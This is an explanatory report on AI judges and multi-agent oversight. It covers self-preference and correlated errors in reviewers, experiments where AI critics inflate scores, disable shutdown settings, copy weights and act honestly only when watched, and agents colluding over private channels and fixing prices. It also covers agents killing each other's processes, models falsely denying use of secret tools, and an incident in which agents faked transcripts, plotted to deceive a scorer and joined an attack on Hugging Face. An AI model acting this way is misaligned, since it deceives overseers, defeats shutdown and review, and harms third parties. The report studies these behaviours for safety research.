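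A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. On maths questions where exactly one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, and Llama 3.3 70B was right 95% of the time.

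The result is less reassuring for the cases where the judge was wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer to a maths question and the other model had the right one, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the judge was rarely wrong. Suppose a judge has the right answer in 96 of 100 comparisons and always chooses it. In the other four, the other model is right, but the judge chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time. About 97% of the judge's votes for itself are then correct, but it rarely catches its own mistakes, which is what a developer wants a reviewer to do.

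A judge can vote for its own wrong answer without favouring itself, if the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for that one just as often, its mistake has nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

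They reran the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. The judges' general difficulty with hard questions explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. GPT-4, the main example of self-preference in 2024, now showed the reverse. It chose its own inferior news summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than it chose inferior summaries by other models.

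Larger models still showed some self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B's rate on maths fell from 54% to 20%, although this is based on only 20 questions. Roytburg and colleagues also doubt Chen and colleagues' recommendation to have the judge reason at length before it votes. This helped in some of their tests but made some Qwen models favour themselves more.

Results for the newest models are similar. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels from the story selections, seven of their ten models rated their own selections higher on average. GPT-5.5 rated its own higher by 0.86 points on the 7-point scale, while Grok 4.3 rated its own lower by 0.67. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average preference was 0.003 points, though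 individual models still varied a good deal. The selections were lists of story ingredients and contained none of a model's own wording, so the result may not hold for prose or code, where a model has more to recognise.

Clear criteria may somewhat reduce AI models' bias toward their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), AI judges scored answers to health questions against lists of specific requirements. One small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The bias was comparatively low for requirements that are easy to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

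Self-preference is probably a minor problem for most orchestrators today. When all the subagents in a tournament run on the judge's model, self-preference cannot favor one entry over another, because the same model produced them all. It matters more when an orchestrator compares its own model's work with another model's. In both cases, a judge is also unreliable on questions it cannot answer itself, which was a larger effect than self-preference in Roytburg and colleagues' data.

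### Measuring shared mistakes

A reviewer that cannot answer a question is much less useful if the author could not answer it either. How often both fail on the same question depends on how much models' mistakes overlap, which researchers have measured in several ways.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. On HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, the average pair among 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would match 33% of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

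Other things being equal, models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Two models can easily give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because people who write exam questions include tempting wrong answers. Two human students would often pick the same one. This measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how common those questions are. Two models that both failed on only one question in a thousand could still give the same wrong answer on every one of those questions.

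Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start instead from how often two models agree on all the questions. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so they subtract the agreement that chance would produce. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and independently, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, which makes 68%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 84%, their score is

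(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A score of 0 means the two models succeed and fail together no more often than chance predicts, and a score of 1 means they always do. Goel and colleagues refine this older measure into CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it doesn't treat a near-tie between two options as a firm choice.

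Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them by this measure. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version. Across the nine judges, the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 after allowing for the models' real accuracy.

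Shared mistakes can produce this result without favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Their judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, sometimes marking correct answers as wrong.

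The shared assumption about the app in the password job is an error of this kind. Reviewing the work in a new conversation would not help, because the reviewer would still make the same assumption.

### How much a second reviewer helps

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the formula from the password job gives

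0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

The second reviewer then misses 60% of the flaws that got past the first, so the share of flaws that get through falls from 20% to 12%. If the reviewers were independent, it would fall to 4%.

A correlation near 0.5 is realistic for current models, at least when they answer questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) measured error correlations among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If two reviewers' misses were correlated at 0.46, both would miss about 11% of flaws; at 0.38, both would miss about 10%. Models from the same family had slightly higher correlations than models from different families, 0.53 against 0.46 on the easier tests and 0.40 against 0.38 on the harder one. On those figures, even a reviewer from another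 family would share many of the mistakes of the model whose work it reviews.

Other studies from 2026 report higher correlations, but for different kinds of error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method, when small models estimated rough quantities. Models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors. According to the paper, errors in the answer key would also make models appear to share mistakes. Both studies measure how far off a number is, so their correlations cannot go directly into the formula for missed flaws.

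Data from actual reviews is scarce. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the same model overlapped on 52% of the planted errors that at least one of them found. For reviews by different models, the overlap was between 37% and 46%. This suggests that changing the model changes some of what a review finds, but the overlap does not measure how correlated the misses are.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the models share no defect, because some flaws are harder to spot than others. Suppose two reviewers catch every flaw in an easy group that makes up 60% of all flaws, and each independently misses half of the remaining 40%. Each then misses 20% overall and both miss 10%, a correlation of 0.375. Josef Chen measured almost exactly this correlation on the harder test.

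*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well models understand their teammates in cooperative tasks such as the card game Hanabi, found that shared difficulty explained most of the association between the models' errors. Differences in difficulty alone predicted that models would fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if their errors were independent. Difficulty may also help explain why strong models make such similar mistakes, since the questions they still get wrong tend to be the hard ones. The developer ends up with the flaw whatever the cause, but if the cause is difficulty, a better reviewer or a test is more likely to help than a different reviewer.

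With three or more reviewers, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often they all miss the same flaw. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of flaws and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, all three could miss as few as 4% of flaws or as many as 12%. The third reviewer could therefore catch between none and two-thirds of the flaws that the first two both miss.

Josef Chen proves this point in general and finds that real models all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 models he tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%), while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small number of problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models all failed on 7.9% of coding tasks, which he graded by running the programs.

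Some designers of multi-agent systems underestimate the problem of correlated errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having many agents do the same step and taking a consensus. It claims that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could reach 3.4 errors per million even with an error correlation of about 0.99. But at that correlation, the paper's own formula gives an error rate of almost 5%, about the same as for a single agent.

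On the Colombian law test, a majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

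## Experiments on whether AI agents side with one another

An AI reviewer might recognise a fault in another agent's work and approve the work anyway to protect that agent. This differs from a reviewer that approves bad work because it is lenient or shares the author's mistake. In 2026, researchers ran several experiments that gave AI agents a chance to protect one another in this way, or to profit by working together against others.

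### Grading an agent that a bad mark would shut down

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect one another from shutdown. The eight models tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each model works as a "critic" at a fictional company, where it either grades another AI agent or looks after the server that holds that agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the critic does its job faithfully, the company will shut the other agent down. The critic receives no instruction to prevent the shutdown.

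An outside replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, describes the six scenarios:

| Kind of misconduct | The critic's job | How it could protect the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score inflation | Grade a year of steady losses from A to C, where a C means shutdown | Award a better grade |
| Score inflation | Mark 20 of the agent's answers, too many of them wrong for a pass | Invent a passing score |
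| Tampering | Do the same marking with access to a settings file | Switch off the shutdown setting |
| Faking compliance | Do the same marking, sometimes after a warning that people are watching | Mark honestly only when watched |
| Copying weights | Move only recent files off a server, when the agent's weights are old | Move the weights anyway |
| Copying weights | Delete files, including the weights, to free up space | Save the weights on another server first |

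The critic also learns how well it has worked with the other agent in the past. Their trust score is 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the condition. The critic may come across this history in a company file, read about it both there and in its prompt, or retrieve it from memory before starting.

All eight models protected the other agent in some way, even when their history with it was bad, and did so more when it was good. The most striking rates are in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), which reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials and Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's weights in up to 97%.

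Neither rate measures score inflation, which matters more for review because every reviewer gives a verdict, while a code reviewer rarely has access to another model's weights or shutdown settings. Some critics inflated scores on purpose. Gemini 3 Pro made up elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and its notes show that it wanted to get the other agent over the threshold. Potter and colleagues subtract a baseline rate when they calculate how often this happens, so a critic that is only careless should not count as protective.

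The replication covered five of the eight models. Critics running on all five favoured the other agent in their evaluations, and did so more strongly when the history was good. The replicators say they can confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. They report 50 runs per condition in the text but 100 in a table. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup, so the 99.7% may be a poor guide to how that model behaves now.

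Score inflation was modest in OLMo 3 7B, the one small model for which the replicators break down the total. Its rates for the four kinds of misconduct add up to 15.1 percentage points. Copying weights and faking compliance account for 7.8 of these, leaving about 7 for score inflation and tampering together. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models protected other agents more often than larger ones, though not at every step in size. A developer who picks a small model as a cheap reviewer may therefore get a more lenient one.

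Even a deliberately inflated score is not collusion here, because the graded agent did not do worse work expecting a sympathetic critic. If agents learned that critics cover for them, they could start to rely on it.

### Why a model might protect another

The models might have acted out of loyalty to other AI systems, or the prompts might have pushed them towards this behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research which found that models in earlier experiments schemed to save themselves largely because their prompts stressed how important their goals were. Without that language, the risk of scheming dropped to almost nothing. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

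In the scenarios, the critic also reads that it has a trusted partner and that a low grade will end that partner's existence, and the replication confirms that the trust score affects the critic's behavior. A Claude Code reviewer normally reads neither cue, and the subagent that wrote the code stops after reporting, whatever the verdict. But an orchestrator could add both cues to the task message, for example by writing that the author has been an excellent colleague and will be replaced if its code is rejected. Developers who want honest verdicts therefore have a reason to keep the consequences for the author out of the message.

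A related objection is that the company and its files are invented, and the models may have noticed. *ShutdownMod* (2026) partly addresses this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of real agent work. In the main experiment, where agents had a procedure for verifying that a request was genuine, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, at 11.7%, which rose to 47.5% without the procedure. Two AI judges also estimated how likely each transcript was to be a test. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for recordings of developers' actual conversations, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from ordinary use. For two standard benchmarks, the averages were about 0.95 and 0.98.

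The low rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are compatible with the peer-preservation results, because the requests concerned the agent's own shutdown, most of the models were newer, and the agents could not prevent a request from being made. The same method would work well for studying AI reviewers. A researcher could take a recorded code review, add one line saying that the code's author will be replaced if the work fails, and see whether the verdict changes.

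Potter and colleagues also mention role-play as a possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real wish to preserve other models. Song argues that the practical implications are the same whichever explanation is correct. That may be true for a single job, but a role-playing model should stop once its surroundings no longer suggest the role, whereas a real preference would carry over to routine code reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently when the researchers ran it in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two harnesses that companies use, though the scenario was still fictional. The replication team also had another model classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99% of the transcripts with misconduct, Kimi had recognized the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. This makes confusion an unlikely explanation,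 but a role-playing model would write the same reasoning.

Some models openly refused tasks for moral reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused tasks that would lead to another agent's shutdown, calling them "unethical" and arguing that the agent deserved an appeal. Claude Opus 4.5 also refused some tasks in the original study. A developer who gets a refusal knows that there is no verdict and can ask someone else, while one who gets an inflated score thinks that the work has passed.

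Concern for whoever stands to lose would also explain the inflated scores. The replicators tested this by keeping the shared history but replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference. With 50 runs per group and rates near one half, the difference is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a moderate preference for AI agents. Still, the result suggests that critics go easy on anyone who would suffer from a bad mark. Not telling the reviewer about the consequences might therefore help even if using a reviewer from another model family does not.

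Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, compared how AI models evaluate themselves and their peers. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 faced shutdown decisions about themselves, about themselves with a peer in the scenario, and about a peer. GPT-4o protected itself 1% of the time without a peer in the scenario and 43% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. Potter and colleagues found a similar but smaller change in Gemini 3 Pro, which disabled its own shutdown 1% of the time when alone and 31% when a peer was present.

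Yang also found that some models protected the peer itself. The four models fell into three groups, which quietly overrode the decision, refused on principle or complied fully. Full compliance by even one model counts against the idea that AI systems generally protect one another. The large effect on self-protection is harder to interpret, because a second AI might matter to the model or might only make the scenario more like a story about machines sticking together. Either way, a developer who tested each model alone would have missed this effect, just as testing either advertising agent alone would miss that the two skip asking their manager when both are present.

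### What a private channel changes

In these experiments one agent does another a favour, but a pair of agents can also help each other at the expense of a team. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much the pair gains. Its agents share out software tickets, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings, discussing the job before each makes its own choices. Every agent has instructions to get the best result for the whole team, and the rules of each task determine exactly how much each agent contributes to that result.

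The measure starts from an agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice:

*δᵢ* = (the most agent *i* could have earned, given what the others did) − (what agent *i* earned).

A pair's "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair, where regret is how far an agent falls short of its best possible result. If the pair's regrets are 1 and 3 and the other four agents' are 4, 5, 5 and 6, the averages are 2 and 5, so the advantage is 3. To find out what a private channel adds, the researchers also ran the same tasks with every agent on one public channel and compared the results.

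Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models this way. When two agents got a private channel but no instruction to misuse it, their advantage rose in 11 models (58%). The researchers call this "unprompted collusion". When they also told the pair to maximise the pair's combined reward, the advantage rose in 15 models.

The first count, 11 of 19 models, is weak evidence by itself. If the channel made no difference and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. If the instruction likewise made no difference, 15 or more would go up only about 1% of the time, so it probably had an effect.

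The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the extra opportunity to talk. Two colleagues who talk more will often coordinate better without cheating anyone. The example they give of an unprompted exchange is one most managers would welcome. One agent claims a task that suits its skills, suggests another for its partner and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The unprompted pairs had little effect on the team's overall result.

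An agent's role made a clearer difference than the channel. In the hospital task, one agent hands out scarce supplies to the departments. When the researchers gave pairs of agents selfish instructions, pairs that included the supplies agent reliably did well for themselves, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they had too few options. The successful pairs usually left the hospital's overall result about as good as before, so a manager who looked only at that result would have seen nothing wrong. An orchestrator that assigns work and passes on information has the same kind of leverage as the supplies agent.

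Teams whose agents could all talk to each other were less prone to unprompted collusion than teams with sparser connections. This seems to conflict with Drexler's condition that collusion is easier when any agent can reach any other, but Drexler was worried about systems that might all collude. Here most of the team was honest, so more connections also meant more chances to check what a colluding agent claimed.

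### Accepting an unfair advantage

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a private channel with no choice in the matter, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents choose whether to have one. They mainly used Liar's Bar, a four-player card game. A player lays cards face down and says what they are, and only the next player can challenge the claim. The game is very different from code review, but the challenger does a reviewer's job, because a false claim succeeds if the only player who can object stays silent.

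Before playing, an agent was offered either a secret channel to a partner of its choice or secret strategic hints for both of them. The agent was told that the tool was unfair to the other players, and it was free to refuse. Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

Small open models then continued playing with the tools. With a secret channel, partners shared their hands in 80% of messages and promised not to challenge each other in 74%. Their challenge rate dropped from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. They bluffed only slightly more often, so most of the gain came from challenging less.

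Refusals depended heavily on the wording. When the offer left out the language about unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the secret channel every time and the hints about half the time. Newer models varied in a similar way:

| Share of offers accepted | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
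| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout. That is reasonable when the offer describes the private channel as unfair, but less so when the wording is neutral, since it is normal for an agent to have a private channel to a partner. In a coding job, the author and reviewer might need one to discuss a bug. The neutral results are still a warning, because an orchestrator that wanted the two to cover for each other would be unlikely to describe the channel as unfair.

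Unlike a review, the game also rewards winning at other players' expense. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. Removing the instruction did not change what the eight open models accepted or refused.

### Prices, identical habits and turf wars

Agents that care only about their own results can still collude if doing so improves those results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sell goods bought at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes prices down towards cost. Once Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began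 colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

They needed no loyalty to do this. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit of *π* per round at a high price. One of them can undercut the rest and take nearly all of *π* once, but a price war then wipes out everyone's profits. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, keeping to the high price is worth *π*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)), so it pays when

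*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The chance of another round has to be at least 67% for three sellers to keep colluding, and at least 87.5% for eight. Bigger groups are therefore harder to hold together, but not by much if the game goes on for long.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, although honest competitors also match prices. A cartel differs from them by keeping its prices well above cost.

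Copies of a model may also arrive at the same price because they reason in similar ways, and Anthropic found many examples of this similarity. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. When asked for short stories on any subject, several agents in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In one run of a task with a shared job queue, agents sent the system 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

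Acting alike did not make the agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone betrays, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. An agent that chose as though its copies would make the same choice should have kept cooperating, so these agents probably did not reason about copies as Yudkowsky expects more advanced systems to. This evidence comes from one game, in which the agents could also talk to one another.

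Agents with similar habits can reach agreement without arranging it. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, with the decisive facts split among them so that no agent had the whole case for the better option. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups tended to base their choice on what every agent already knew. In a review panel, the only reviewer that had noticed the mobile app might drop the point once the others approved.

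The clearest evidence against a general loyalty among AI agents comes from the experiment that Anderson cited. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had orders to convert one codebase to different programming languages in four hours. The copies did not know about one another at first, and they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some locked the others' accounts, and some wrote programs that kept killing the others' processes. One of these programs had a name chosen to look like a system health monitor.

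Over 120 runs per model, most of the conflicts between agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved, whereas 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

A truce is better than sabotage, but it is also an agreement among agents. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in the language Rust steered the contest towards measures that would favour it, and reminded itself in its notes not to get caught. The losing agents then abandoned their own users' requests. Models that are better at making truces may therefore also be better at making deals that nobody authorised.

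### Catching agents that collude

To look for collusion, Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the agents' conversations and score each one from 0 to 5. When the pair had been told to look after itself, the average score rose by at least one point for 15 of the 19 models. Without that instruction, it rose that much for only 2, although the pair's advantage had risen for 11. If the private channel caused those gains, the judge failed to detect most of them, but they could also have come from luck or ordinary teamwork, in which case there was no collusion to detect.

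Conversations can also look worse than the actions that follow. The researchers saw agents plan to collude but then often choose as honest agents would, which they call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, those with more suspicious-looking conversations did not gain a larger advantage. An auditor relying only on the judge would therefore accuse some pairs that did no harm. Agents might also hide their meaning in ordinary-looking text, which a judge of this kind could easily miss.

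Measuring what agents gain avoids these problems but needs information that developers rarely have. Nakamura and colleagues knew the value of every possible choice and which two agents formed the pair. Nobody has a formula for the value of every choice in a code review. An auditor who didn't know the pair would have to test every possible one, and 20 agents make 190 pairs. If the test wrongly flags 5% of innocent pairs, it will flag nine or ten even when no agents are colluding. Simpler measures can still help. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against independent information each significantly reduced collusion.

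In the peer-preservation study, the models reasoned on a scratchpad that supposedly nobody would read, and some wrote openly about how to protect the other agent. Kahn suggests that companies monitor such notes. This should work for models that write as openly as Kimi K2.5, but some critics in the same study behaved honestly when they thought people were watching, and a model like that might also learn to keep its plans out of the notes.

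Asking the agents afterwards is less reliable. Zeng and Rudzicz asked newer models that had accepted a secret tool under neutral wording to report whether they had done so. The models falsely denied it in 72 of 456 reports, and in 65 of those 72 cases they had kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the observer supposedly could not check the record. Under that condition, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, accounting for at least two-thirds of all the false denials, while Claude Opus 5 never did. The game may have encouraged false denials, since players win it by bluffing. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting fair tools, when it had nothing to hide.

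## Incidents in which AI agents organised other agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could talk to one another and often gave them a reason to misbehave. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI began working together without anyone planning it. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they found a way to exchange messages, gave one another assignments and tried to cheat on the test they were taking. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

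Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed which agents did what. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

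### An impossible test and an imaginary reader

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can break into software. Each task names one weakness that the agent must use and hides a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the named weakness does not lead to the flag. The designers did not intend this, and the agents had no warning. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test from July 7, some with enough budget to run for days.

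Each agent had its own closed environment, but they all installed software through the same internal service. Agents stuck on impossible tasks searched this service for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages, and by July 13 the total was more than 70,000 messages and files.

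Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that the agents needed less than four hours to find a cheat that produced the right flag for any task. They could have passed the test by submitting these flags, because OpenAI did not check how agents obtained them.

The agents did not know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would include an AI model that read their transcripts and failed any agent that had not used the named weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, since they expected the scorer to find that moment in its transcript.

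In much of their later work on the board, the agents tried to deceive this imaginary reader. They looked for ways to make the tasks easier, interfere with the scoring and falsify their own records. Agents faked results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the method, and they saw no agent erase anything already on record. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier counts with looser criteria gave around 50%.

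The agents being checked tried to collude. The attempt does not seem to have worked, since by July 13 they had found no general way past the scorer they imagined. The incident was also a correlated error, because hundreds of agents shared a wrong belief about the scorer and kept working on a problem that did not exist.

### Who gave the orders

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 joined the board. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] had a much larger budget left, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research.

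PHASEONE[big] then began acting as an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed it. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Some of these agents became "owners" of a project and passed parts of it on to others. The faking of transcripts, for example, began when PHASEONE[big] divided the early research between itself and two other agents. PHASEONE[big] was poisoned, so it had a particular interest in finding a way to alter records.

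While PHASEONE[big] was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. That share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample this small, the true share of agents could plausibly be between about 15% and 50%.

PHASEONE[big] could have reached this many agents with a tenth of the assignments, even without a long chain of command. If an agent receives four assignments, and each has a 10% chance of coming from PHASEONE[big], the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The figures show that PHASEONE[big] was influential, but most assignments came from other agents.

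The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to it but was not one of the main coordinators, and it seems to have lost interest when the attack produced nothing it could use. An AI analysis of the records identified eleven agents as the main coordinators. All eleven had stopped running by early on July 12, and the attack lost momentum soon afterwards. This could mean that the group depended on its leaders, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

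The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could call a "hold" to stop others from changing something, or announce a plan and give others a chance to "veto" it. Sometimes this worked well. When the owner of a shared file went silent, one agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

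Messages on the board carried no proof of who had written them, so an agent could give orders in another's name. One did so by accident and triggered an action that nobody had wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had signed 429 messages by July 13. The signatures protected agents only if recipients checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signed order without doing so.

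### Persuading agents to risk their own tasks

Some experiments could help the group only if an agent put its own task at risk. For instance, an agent had to submit its answer to see how the scorer behaved, which normally ended its run before it could learn anything. PHASEONE[big] therefore assigned several long-running agents as recruiters, to find agents with little budget left and try to persuade them to volunteer for these experiments.

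The recruiters sometimes pressured other agents. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise. That agent argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would "save hundreds". In its reasoning, KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but decided: "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

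This argument depended on the mistaken belief about the scorer. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks that it has a 1% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. It expects to lose 0.01 passes itself and gain 3 for the others. But if everyone could already pass by submitting the flag, it gives up a certain pass and gains nothing for the others. An agent that cared about the group and reasoned carefully could still do the wrong thing, because everyone it could ask shared the same false belief.

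The agent that first proposed testing the scorer in this way prepared an ambitious experiment of its own, but deleted it minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too great. One recruit worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but agreed after others told it to go ahead. The group had no way to force either agent to take part.

### Joining the attack and refusing

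On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day it found a way to extract files from one of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

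| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or the division of labour | 25 |
| To get a target program reset | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

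The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The same analysis found that about 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or earlier records. Most were therefore looking for clues about how to deceive the scorer, so it is incomplete to describe the attack as a theft of test answers.

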